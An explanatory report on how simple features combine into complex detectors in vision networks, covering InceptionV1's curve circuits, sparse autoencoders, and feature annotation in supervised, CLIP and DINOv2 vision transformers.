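# How simple features combine into complex detectors in vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2

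## Vision transformers, their training, and what a detector is

A neural network for images passes a picture's pixel values through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Training sets the weights used in these computations. In a trained network, some of the numbers track things a person can describe, such as an edge at one angle, a curve, the top row of the picture or a dog's snout. A unit that produces such a number is called a detector. Later layers tend to hold detectors for more complicated things than early layers do, presumably because the network builds later detectors from earlier ones.

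In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued that simple features combine into complex detectors in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They traced a circle detector back to curves, and a dog head detector back to eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Vision transformers (ViTs), a later type of image network, have a quite different internal structure. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looks for the same kind of combination in three ViTs: CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on class labels.

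### One image through a ViT-B/16

Researchers first built the transformer, a network design, to process text as a sequence of words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible, using a sequence of small squares cut from the picture. In the name ViT-B/16, B stands for the "Base" size and 16 is the width of each square, or patch, in pixels.

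A vision transformer first divides an image into patches. For example, a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels can be divided into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all, each 16 pixels square. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to get the patch's token, which here is also a vector of 768 numbers. This step, called the patch embedding, is linear, so each number in the token is a weighted sum of the patch's pixel values. Each set of weights acts as a filter over the patch and can already respond to a colour or to a boundary between light and dark.

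The network then adds a position embedding to each token. This is a learned vector that depends only on the patch's place in the sequence. Before training, these vectors hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, such as the fact that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. The network also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and starts from the same learned vector for every image, bringing the total to 197 tokens.

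Twelve layers follow, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j and turns the results into weights that sum to 1:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √64)

The head then adds up the value vectors of all the tokens in these proportions and passes the sum to token i. A ViT-B has twelve heads in each layer, each with its own matrices and each working in 64 dimensions. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately, using the same weights for every token. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768.

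Neither part overwrites the token. Each adds its output to what is already there:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

Layer normalisation (LN) only rescales the vector before each part uses it. After twelve layers, a token's vector is its starting value plus 24 additions, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever layer 2 adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. This complicates circuit tracing, because a feature found at layer 5 may be new or left over from layer 4. At the end, the classifier uses only the class token.

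A convolutional network uses fixed weights to connect each position to its neighbours. In InceptionV1, a 5 by 5 set of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one, with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that the strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the weights show the spatial arrangement directly. In a ViT, attention heads instead compute for each image how much each patch draws from every other patch, near or far, and no fixed weight connects a patch to the one on its right.

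Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the MLPs are the only local part of the layers and that the model must learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch. It therefore needs a lot of training data. When they trained on the mid-sized ImageNet collection (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes) without strong regularisation, their models were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million images, their models matched or beat the convolutional networks. A detector for a curve that runs across several patches also depends on attention, because some head has to carry information between the patches before any single token can represent the whole curve.

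### Three ways to train the same kind of network

Supervised training is the simplest method. A final linear layer turns the class token into one score per class, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the correct label. Any feature that helps tell the classes apart is useful under this objective, whether or not it belongs to the object.

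CLIP is trained on images paired with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million such pairs from the internet. One network, the image encoder, turns each image into a vector, and another, the text encoder, turns each caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N matching pairs, raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for those pairs, and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. The batch size was 32,768, which gives over a billion mismatched pairs per step. This method is called contrastive training, and the mismatched pairs are called negative pairs.

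DINOv2 uses neither labels nor captions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, describe a procedure called self-distillation, which runs two copies of a network, a "student" and a "teacher", on different crops of the same picture. A small extra network turns each copy's class token into scores over a long list of learned prototypes, and the scores become probabilities, p_s for the student and p_t for the teacher. The loss is

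L = −Σ p_t log p_s

This loss is smallest, for a given teacher output, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training adjusts the student's weights, and the teacher's weights are a slow moving average of them. A second loss applies the same formula patch by patch. Training hides some patches from the student, and this loss compares the student's output at those positions with that of the teacher, which receives the whole crop.

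Neither of DINOv2's two main losses contains a negative pair, although Oquab and colleagues place the model in a broad "discriminative" family that includes contrastive methods. Both losses reward agreement between outputs for the same picture, without pushing outputs for different pictures apart.

DINOv2's core loss is non-contrastive, but the other images in a batch still affect training in two ways. First, the procedure normalises the teacher's scores across the whole batch, which keeps the network from giving every image the same output. Second, it adds a term called the KoLeo regulariser, −(1/n) Σ log d_i, where d_i is the distance from image i's vector to its nearest neighbour in the batch. This term spreads the vectors out by penalising small distances. Adding it raised the score on a benchmark for retrieving matching photographs from 55.6 to 63.9.

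Oquab and colleagues trained their largest DINOv2 model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, by the procedure above. They then used it as a fixed teacher to train the smaller models, including the Base size, without hiding any patches. The DINOv2 model in the comparison is therefore partly a compressed copy of a larger network.

The names CLIP and DINOv2 refer to training methods and don't specify an architecture. Radford and colleagues trained eight image encoders with CLIP, five of them convolutional ResNets and three vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares a supervised ViT-B/16, a CLIP ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 ViT-B/14. All three are vision transformers of the same size, so differences between them are evidence about training, not about how transformers differ from other architectures.

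The three models are not perfectly matched, so a difference between them can't be attributed to the loss function alone. DINOv2's 14-pixel patches divide a 224-pixel image into 256 tokens instead of 196, and this version also has registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch. DINOv2 also learned from a different set of images, 142 million that an automatic pipeline had selected.

The losses differ in one way that bears directly on local detectors. In the supervised ViT and in CLIP, the loss depends on the final class token, so training shapes the patch tokens only through what the class token draws from them. DINOv2 has a loss on the patch tokens themselves. When Oquab and colleagues removed this masked-patch loss, the model's score for labelling every pixel fell from 47.1 to 44.2. This is a reason to expect good local features in DINOv2, though it does not show which features are there.

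### Why single neurons mislead, and what a sparse autoencoder does

A single neuron, meaning one number in a layer's activation vector, is sometimes a detector for one thing, as with InceptionV1's curve neurons, but often it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they optimised an image to make the neuron fire, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle property that cats and cars might share. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they are a serious obstacle to following a computation. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

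The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in very small networks. A layer with d neurons can hold only d features if each has its own neuron, but many more if each has its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. These directions overlap a little, which matters little as long as few features are active at once. Rare features can therefore share space with less interference than common ones. This fits the observation that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than simple edges.

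It is less clear how far the toy results apply to large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* expresses more confidence in the basic phenomenon than in its exact geometry, and a 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still calls superposition a hypothesis. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks.

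If features are directions, and only a few are on at a time, it should be possible to recover them from the activations. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The version that matters here, the TopK autoencoder, computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix W_enc produces one score for each feature in the dictionary, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is b plus the directions of the k kept features, each multiplied by its score. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂.

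For example, suppose a layer has two neurons but represents four features: "line", "green", "fur" and "sky". Let b = (1, 1), let k = 2, and let each row of W_enc be half its feature's direction. The direction for "line" is (1, 1) and the direction for "green" is (1, −1). If a patch contains a line at strength 3 and green at strength 1, its activation is (1, 1) + 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (5, 3).

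| Feature | Direction in the two neurons | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| line | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| green | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| fur | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| sky | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0 |

Neuron 1 rises for both lines and green, and neuron 2 rises for both lines and fur, so either neuron alone is ambiguous. The autoencoder separates the features, giving z = (3, 1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly (5, 3). With k = 1, the autoencoder would keep only the line feature and return (4, 4). The remainder, x − x̂, would then be (1, −1), which is the direction of green. This remainder is called the error term. In a real autoencoder it is rarely zero, and it may contain features that the dictionary missed.

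In the same toy example, the autoencoder can also misidentify a patch's features without any reconstruction error. If sky is added to the patch at strength 1, the activation becomes (4, 2) and the scores become 2, 1, −1 and −2. The autoencoder then gives line a strength of 2, green a strength of 1 and sky a strength of 0. It reconstructs the activation perfectly but describes the patch incorrectly, because line and sky point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Superposition depends on such features rarely occurring together. Good reconstruction alone does not prove that a dictionary has found the features the network uses.

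In a ViT-B, the vector x has 768 numbers and the dictionary has thousands of entries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, favour TopK because it fixes the number of active features directly. Earlier autoencoders penalised the total activation, which also pushed every active feature towards zero. With this formula, TopK could keep a negative score if fewer than k scores were positive. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which applies TopK autoencoders to vision models, avoids this by setting negative scores to zero first.

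The autoencoder processes each token separately, so a feature has an activation at every patch. Researchers can overlay these activations on the image to see where the feature responds. The label L3#801 means feature 801 at layer 3, counting layers from 0. Feature numbers are specific to one dictionary for one model, so L3#801 in CLIP is unrelated to L3#801 in DINOv2.

### Detectors, circuits and evidence of assembly

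In this report, a detector is a feature or neuron that responds to one describable property of the image. A few images that make a neuron fire strongly are weak evidence that it is, say, a curve detector. For their curve neurons, Olah and colleagues also checked weaker responses, drew artificial curves at many angles, and rotated real examples to see the response fall in one neuron and rise in the next. They still left open the possibility that some rare second stimulus might also activate the neurons.

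A circuit is a small graph of linked features that researchers propose to explain how the network computes an output or a later feature. In InceptionV1, the links are the network's weights. In a ViT, an attention step and an MLP lie between two features in the residual stream, so no single weight connects them, and researchers have to measure or approximate how strongly one affects the other. Such a link is weaker evidence than a weight, which can be read directly from the network.

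To test whether a network builds a curve detector from line detectors, we can set the line features to a neutral value and see whether the curve feature's response drops. This is better evidence than both features responding to the same picture, because every curve contains short, nearly straight stretches, so the two would respond together even if neither affected the other. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures the drop in response and calls it causality. The drop has to be compared with the effect of removing other features at the same layer, because almost any damage to a network disturbs what comes later.

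Removing an earlier feature can weaken a later curve detector even if the later one isn't assembled from simpler parts. The earlier feature may already be the curve detector, and the residual stream may have merely carried it forward. Evidence of assembly has to show that the earlier features each respond to a part and that the later one responds to the whole. The arrangement of the parts should also matter, so the curve detector should respond less when line segments that form a curve are shuffled around the picture.

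The most demanding test of whether researchers understand how a detector's parts combine is to set the weights by hand and check that the detector works. Olah and colleagues report building artificial neurons this way that closely mimic the curve detectors of InceptionV1.

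## How InceptionV1 builds curve detectors

Between 2018 and 2021, a team at OpenAI that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves, starting from the pixels. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and researchers have since turned to how detectors combine in transformers. The curve neurons are still a useful standard because the team could read the connections between neurons from the weights, then check their interpretation by rebuilding the detectors by hand.

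### What the curve neurons respond to

The main curve detectors are ten neurons in the network's fifth layer, mixed3b, or 3b for short. Each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so it produces a grid of activations instead of a single number. A function called a ReLU then sets negative activations to zero, and a neuron "fires" wherever its activation is above zero. The curve neurons fire at only about 10% of positions.

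Each curve neuron responds most strongly to curves at one angle, its preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues put the radius of these curves at about 60 pixels, although the neurons also respond to much tighter and much flatter ones. The neurons' preferred orientations span the full circle, so a curve at almost any angle activates at least one of them.

Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on how a curve neuron responds. It responds to both a plain drawn arc and the rim of a clock in a photograph. Its response is stronger if the two sides of the curve differ in colour, but the particular colours matter little. It also responds slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel. The researchers called this effect "combing" and had several possible explanations for it, none clearly better than the others.

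Nobody trained the network to detect curves. The curve neurons presumably arose because later layers could use them to distinguish the classes, many of which are dog breeds.

### Ruling out other explanations

Clocks appear in many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of these neurons, 3b:379 (neuron 379 in layer 3b). Judging by these photographs alone, the neuron could be a clock detector.

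Feature visualisation is one way to check whether the curve neurons respond to curves themselves. It adjusts the pixels of an image until a neuron fires as strongly as possible. For the curve neurons, this always produced images of curves, even when the procedure also rewarded the images for differing from each other. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so a clock face that merely tends to accompany curves should not appear.

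Olah and colleagues borrowed another test from neuroscience, the tuning curve, which plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus, such as its angle. They took photographs that activated one curve neuron, rotated them in small steps and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each neuron's response formed a bell-shaped bump around the orientation it responds to most, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of one thing, because ten unrelated detectors that all responded to curved objects would not peak in order as the photographs rotated.

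Rotating a photograph changes only its angle, so the team also drew curves from scratch, which let them separately vary the radius, orientation, colour and whether the shape was filled in. Some of these drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The strongest responses came from curves with roughly the radius and orientation that feature visualisation had suggested.

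Straight lines also caused a partial response, within a narrow range of angles. To test whether the neurons respond to curvature or to any shape that points the right way, the team drew two straight lines that meet at a corner, then rounded the corner off in stages. The peak response grew stronger as the shape became rounder, so the curvature itself matters. However, the neurons had a weakness on these drawings, because barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift their activation by several standard deviations.

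When the neuron fires, it usually fires weakly, and these tests provide little evidence about what it responds to then. To find out, the team sampled photographs from every band of activation for 3b:379. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, and the most negative values (before the ReLU) came from curves facing the wrong way.

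The weak activations were less clear. Many of those images had no curve that Cammarata could see, and because strong activations are rare, the weak ones dominate a simple count. If each image counts in proportion to the neuron's activation, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total, which is low for a neuron thought to detect only curves. The team attributed much of the rest to labelling mistakes. They multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights into 3b:379 to see which parts of an image had made it fire, and in many of the "unrelated" images they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Labelling mistakes don't explain every case, so the evidence that 3b:379 detects curves is much stronger for its high activations than for its low ones.

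### From edges to lines to curves

The tests above examine only the neuron's inputs and outputs. The weights show how the network produces the neuron's response. An earlier neuron excites a later one through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative weight.

The first layer, conv2d0, works directly on the pixels. It consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour contrast detectors. Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. A Gabor filter is a small pattern of light and dark stripes that responds to an edge at one angle. Its response can disappear if the light and dark sides swap or the edge moves slightly. Most Gabor filters therefore come in pairs, each with the other's weights multiplied by −1, so that one responds where the other doesn't.

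The second layer, conv2d1, combines only neurons at the same position. It adds up several Gabor filters with similar angles, including both members of a pair. The resulting detector responds to an edge at a given angle whichever side is darker, and depends less on the edge's exact position. Edges at right angles inhibit it. These detectors feed the curve neurons, which is one reason the curve neurons also respond whichever side is darker.

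The third layer, conv2d2, has weights that cover a 3 by 3 square of positions, so it can combine edges in different places. A neuron detects lines when its strong weights lie in a row that runs in the same direction as the edges. About a quarter of the neurons in this layer are of roughly this type. Others combine edges whose angles change gradually from one position to the next, so they detect tiny curves.

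Line detectors also use colour. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) traces the weights from colour contrast detectors to line detectors. Whatever the hues, a colour boundary that runs along the line excites the line detector, and one that cuts across the line inhibits it. The line detector can therefore respond to a boundary between red and green or between blue and yellow, but its output doesn't show which one was present.

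The fourth layer, mixed3a, has larger curve detectors built from the lines and small curves of conv2d2. They already resemble the neurons in mixed3b but have a defect the team called an echo. A detector for the top of a circle also responds weakly to the bottom of one, which is the same curve turned by 180°.

The echoes are gone in 3b, and the weights suggest why. A 3b curve detector has positive weights from early curve detectors with a similar orientation. These weights follow the shape of the curve, so the neuron adds up evidence for short curved pieces at each point. Early curve detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so an upside-down curve lowers the neuron's value at every point, which would cancel a weak echo. Early curve detectors whose orientation differs slightly from the neuron's often have stronger positive weights towards the end of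 the curve that better matches their angle.

Line detectors also feed the curve neurons. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the work in the Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters turn into "proto-lines", which build lines and early curves, which together build the final curves. At each stage, the positive weights lie along the tangent of the shape the later neuron detects.

This account is incomplete. Between 3a and 3b, the network compresses the layer into fewer channels and then applies the 5 by 5 weights. Olah and colleagues multiply the two steps into a single set of weights, which ignores a ReLU between them. They also report many small weights whose role they don't understand. They saw nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing, but the small weights could still have some effect together.

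### A toy curve detector

An invented example with three positions (left, middle and right) shows how such weights work. At each position there are three line detectors, for rising, flat and falling lines, and each outputs 1 if its line is present and 0 if not. The curve detector for an upper arc, the shape of a hill, has these weights:

| Line detector | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
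| rising | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| flat | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| falling | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The detector adds up the weights of the lines that are present. It then subtracts a threshold of 1 and sets any negative result to zero:

output = max(0, score − 1)

| Picture | Left | Middle | Right | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper arc | rising | flat | falling | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
| lower arc | falling | flat | rising | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
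| straight horizontal line | flat | flat | flat | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 |

Of these three pictures, only the upper arc activates the detector. The lower arc contains the same three line segments with the outer two swapped, so the detector depends on how the segments are arranged. An imperfect arc that rises and then stays flat scores 2 and produces an output of 1, similar to the real neurons' weak response to flattened or incomplete curves.

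The negative weights let the detector distinguish a curve from a texture that contains all of the curve's pieces. Suppose the picture shows a dense weave with rising, flat and falling lines at all three positions. With positive weights alone, the weave would score 3, the same as a perfect arc. With the negative weights, the rising and falling lines cancel at the left and at the right, so the score is 1 and the output is 0. The lower arc would fail to pass the threshold even without the negative weights, because it would score only 1.

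### One pattern of weights for every angle

Rotating the table of weights by 180° gives a detector for the lower arc. A rising line still rises after this rotation, so the only change is that the left and right columns swap. The lower arc then scores 3 and the upper arc −1.

InceptionV1 contains rotated copies of this kind, although nothing in its design requires them and it has to learn a separate set of weights for each angle. Olah and colleagues describe the result with a definition from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A function f is equivariant if

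f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the part of the image around one position, f(x) is the list of activations of the ten curve neurons there, and g is a rotation by one step. On the left-hand side, g rotates the image, while on the right-hand side it moves each of the unrotated image's activations to the next neuron in the list. For the curve neurons, the two sides are approximately equal.

Curve neurons at different angles respond alike to correspondingly rotated curves because their weights follow the same rotation. Olah and colleagues compared four early curve detectors, spaced 90° apart, with four later curve neurons at the same angles. Each early detector excites the later neuron with its own orientation and inhibits the opposite one, and the spatial arrangement of the weights rotates with the orientation. They say they chose these four because their weights were unusually clean, so other curve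 neurons are probably messier.

Because of this symmetry, someone who understands one curve neuron largely understands the other nine, and the same is true of the families of line and edge detectors that feed into them. Shah estimates in the Alignment Newsletter that the symmetry reduces the amount to be explained by a factor of about 50.

One experiment gives evidence that the families are real, and not just patterns that researchers see because they want tidy explanations. The team trained a new network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, whose design forced half of the neurons to have 16 rotated copies and the other half to respond identically at every angle. If the curve neurons of InceptionV1 are one detector in many rotations, the new network should learn a curve detector among its rotated neurons. It did, and it also learned counterparts of several other families that the team had identified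 in 3b. The network classified images very badly because the team had not tried to tune it, but the prediction about its neurons could easily have failed.

The copies aren't perfect. Some families are missing rotated versions. Individual neurons can also have exceptions in their weights that others in the family don't have, so an explanation of one neuron may be slightly wrong for another.

### Writing the weights by hand

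In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building an artificial network with curve detectors, without training it. Olah wrote the first version, and Cammarata extended it for the article. Olah explains in his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the network has around 50,000 parameters, and its author set them without looking at InceptionV1's.

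Cammarata and colleagues then showed drawn curves to both sets of neurons and measured their responses. They found that the handmade neurons approximated the original ones over a range of radii and orientations. The overall pattern was similar, including which neuron responds to which angle and how the response changes with the radius. However, Shah notes that the handmade neurons work less well than the original ones across different colours and textures.

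Edges, lines and early curves, with positive weights along the tangent, are enough to detect clean drawn curves at the right angles, but not to detect curves in ordinary photographs as reliably as InceptionV1 does. In the real network, neurons for colour and texture also feed the shape detectors, and some of the small unexplained weights may contribute too.

The experiment also can't show that InceptionV1 uses this method and no other, since two different sets of weights could give similar responses. The original weights show which links exist, and the handmade network shows that links of this type can detect curves, so together they make a stronger case than either alone.

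The team expected to understand the curve neurons in a week but spent months on them. In his talk, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of the neurons in the early layers.

### The missing curve detectors

Tuning curves show that the ten curve neurons' preferred orientations are unevenly spaced around the circle, with two wide gaps on one side and smaller gaps on the other. Some "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, partly fill the gaps. This arrangement is easier to explain if the network stores some of its curve detectors as combinations of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, than if each neuron is one detector.

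Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such combinations with sparse autoencoders that penalised total activation instead of using TopK. She trained one for each of the first five layers on activations from ImageNet photographs, taking 10 positions per image and favouring those with large activations. Each autoencoder processed 5 billion activations during training. For 3b, the dictionary had eight times as many features as the part of the layer she studied had neurons.

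She then tested the features on the same kind of drawn curves the OpenAI team had used. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles where no neuron did, filling several of the gaps. The new features are as sharply tuned to a single orientation as the old neurons, so they are unlikely to be accidents of the autoencoder's training.

The double curve neuron 3b:359 showed superposition more directly. Of the three features that contributed most to it, two were curve detectors, one for each of its angles, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this third feature was an artifact of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. As the penalty rose, the feature for both angles became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This fits her suspicion, but a heavier penalty changes what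 any autoencoder learns, so the result doesn't settle whether InceptionV1 itself uses a double curve feature.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers its results as examples. It shows what the new features respond to but doesn't trace the weights that build them, which the OpenAI team did for the neurons. InceptionV1 splits layers such as 3b into parallel branches with different filter sizes, and the curve neurons are mainly on the branch with 5 by 5 filters. Gorton at first studied only that branch because she assumed each feature would be confined to one branch. When she later trained an autoencoder on all the branches together, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5 by 5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, but the result is still a problem for the original account, because a circuit that includes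 only this branch's neurons leaves out part of how the network represents curves.

Her later method finds the rotated copies automatically. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton ran InceptionV1 on 32 versions of each image: 16 rotations in steps of 22.5° and their mirror images. A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that receives only the original image's activations and is trained to predict those of all 32 versions. Each feature therefore gets 32 directions in layer 3b, one for each version. If two of these directions are the same, the network represents the feature the same way in both versions.

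The directions for a line feature repeated after 180°, while those for curve features repeated only after a full 360°. The toy example depends on this difference, because a line turned upside down is the same line but an upper arc becomes a lower one. When Gorton grouped features whose directions matched after some rotation or reflection, the groups largely agreed with the families the OpenAI team had identified by eye. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer separated the families much less clearly.

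## How features in a vision transformer are found and named

A vision transformer has fewer readable neurons than InceptionV1, so researchers have to extract features and then work out what each one responds to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* did this for supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2 models. Its circuits consist of these features and error terms, so any fault in the features carries over to the circuits.

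### Training the autoencoders

The researchers ran each model on the training photographs of ImageNet-1K, a 1,000-class dataset. After each layer, they recorded the residual stream for all the patch tokens, the class token and, in DINOv2, the registers. They then trained TopK autoencoders separately for each layer, with 50 passes through the data.

The training loss added a second term, with a weight of 1/32, to the usual reconstruction error. Some dictionary entries, called dead features, had stopped switching on, and the second term trained up to 256 of them to reconstruct that error so that they would come back into use.

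A TopK autoencoder has two main settings: the number of features in the dictionary, f, and the number that can be active at once, k. There were no established values for vision transformers. The researchers therefore tried a range of both and fitted a formula that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had used for language models:

L(f, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_f log f + γ log k log f) + exp(ζ + η log k)

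Here L is the reconstruction loss and the Greek letters are fitted constants. The second term depends only on k, so a larger dictionary can't reduce the loss below it. The formula explained at least 99% of the variance in the loss for every layer of every model.

The researchers kept autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. They calculated this share as

FVU = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

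where x is the token's activation vector and x̂ is the reconstruction. They first normalised x to zero mean and unit variance, so the denominator measures how much the token's 768 numbers vary. At an FVU of 0.15, the typical error in one of these numbers is about 0.39 standard deviations, the square root of 0.15.

The 15% limit is a convention, and an autoencoder can meet it while missing a feature entirely. In the earlier two-neuron example, the autoencoder with k = 1 turned the activation (5, 3) into (4, 4). The squared length is 2 for the error and 34 for the activation, so, ignoring normalisation, only 6% is unexplained, well under the limit. Yet the reconstruction has lost the green feature. A feature that accounts for little of the variance may still matter in a later layer. The circuits include the error term as a separate node, so they can at least show that something unnamed had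 an effect.

Deeper layers generally needed a larger dictionary or more active features to reach the limit, although the last two needed fewer features. Because these settings vary by layer, the autoencoders may divide some layers more finely than others, which could partly explain changes in the features from one layer to the next.

### Why the strongest patches matter

Training produces numbered directions without names. To name a feature, the researchers looked at the patches and whole images that activated it most strongly, and at the classes of those images. They also used the logit lens, which treats an intermediate vector as if it were the network's final one and shows which classes score highest. The lens was most informative in the late layers.

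Researchers studying vision models commonly show only the images that activate a feature most strongly. These images reveal little about early features, which often respond to just a few patches, sometimes only one. If a feature responds to one of the 196 patches in a street scene, the whole photograph could suggest dozens of explanations. Showing the feature's most strongly activating patches in a row may make it obvious that they all contain, say, a diagonal line.

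L0#5, an early feature in the supervised ViT, detects L-shaped corners only when they line up well with the patch grid. It doesn't respond when a corner straddles several patches. For example, if a corner's point lies at the centre of a 16-pixel patch, moving the photograph 8 pixels to the side puts the point on the boundary between two patches, so neither contains the whole L. InceptionV1 applies its filters at closely spaced, overlapping positions, so a filter would still cover the corner.

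Layer 0 includes an attention step that could combine the two parts of the corner, but L0#5 doesn't respond to the combination. Features in later layers draw on more of the image. L5#156, for example, responds to the foreheads of various animals, even though they look quite different.

The researchers did not use feature visualisation, which had helped show that InceptionV1's curve neurons were not clock detectors. They explain that in vision transformers it tends to produce images that are harder to interpret than real examples. They labelled the features by hand because automatic methods often rely on a fixed list of concepts and on what CLIP can represent. Most of the names are therefore based on photographs alone, so a feature that seems to detect one thing might instead detect something that usually appears with it.

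### 6,600 features in eleven categories

The researchers annotated 200 features per layer in each model, 6,600 in all, which corresponds to eleven layers per model. The published circuits end at layer 10. The sample covers only a small part of each dictionary. For example, a layer 8 dictionary with a feature numbered L8#3063 has at least 3,064 entries, so 200 features are less than 7% of it.

They sorted the features into eleven categories. Six of these are particularly relevant to how simple features combine:

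| Category | What the feature captures |
|---|---|
| Line | a straight or curved line within a patch |
| Shape | a distinct geometric shape within a patch, such as a circle or rectangle |
| Colour | a consistent colour, an abrupt change of colour or another property of colour |
| Positional | a fixed place in the image, whatever the image shows |
| Background | the entire area of the image outside the main object |
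| Object | a concrete, identifiable thing, such as a dog, a dog's nose, the sky or the ground |

The other five are texture, semantic (a consistent concept that may have no single word), miscellaneous, polysemantic and uninterpretable.

Some of these definitions differ from everyday usage. Curve detectors count as line features. A feature that responds to the sky counts as an object feature, even when the sky is behind the photograph's main subject. The count of background features therefore excludes detectors for particular kinds of background.

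The researchers grouped similar features and repeatedly cross-checked one another's interpretations. They acknowledge that the labels are still subjective and that they may have missed subtle concepts.

### The blind test

To test whether the features are easier to interpret than neurons, the researchers showed people visualisations of both without saying which was which. They drew 640 visualisations per layer at random from features and neurons. For each one, a rater said whether it was interpretable ("yes" scored 1, "maybe" 0.5 and "no" 0) and gave a brief explanation.

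The researchers rated the visualisations themselves and recruited 16 undergraduate and graduate students with no specialist knowledge of the field to do the same. Each student spent about two hours rating them. In every layer, both groups rated the features as significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

Scores were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. Middle-layer features often responded to more abstract things, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point. These are harder to recognise, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the feature responds to a mixture of things.

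The test is good evidence that autoencoders produce more readable units than neurons, since the raters were blind and saw both kinds in the same format. It doesn't show that the network uses those units. A "yes" means that a rater saw a pattern in the examples, which could be the wrong one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still got plausible automatic explanations for their features. An untrained transformer has learned nothing, so a plausible explanation isn't enough to show that a feature matters to the model.

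### Weaker activations

A name based on the patches that activate a transformer feature most strongly may not fit the patches that activate it weakly. In InceptionV1, the weak activations of curve neuron 3b:379 were much harder to explain than the strong ones, and a transformer feature could behave the same way.

TopK helps a little by keeping only the k highest scores for each token and setting the rest to zero. However, the cut-off then depends on what else is in the patch. A curve feature could stay on with a low score in a plain patch because few other features score higher. Its response to a faint but real curve could be set to zero in a crowded patch, where many other features score higher.

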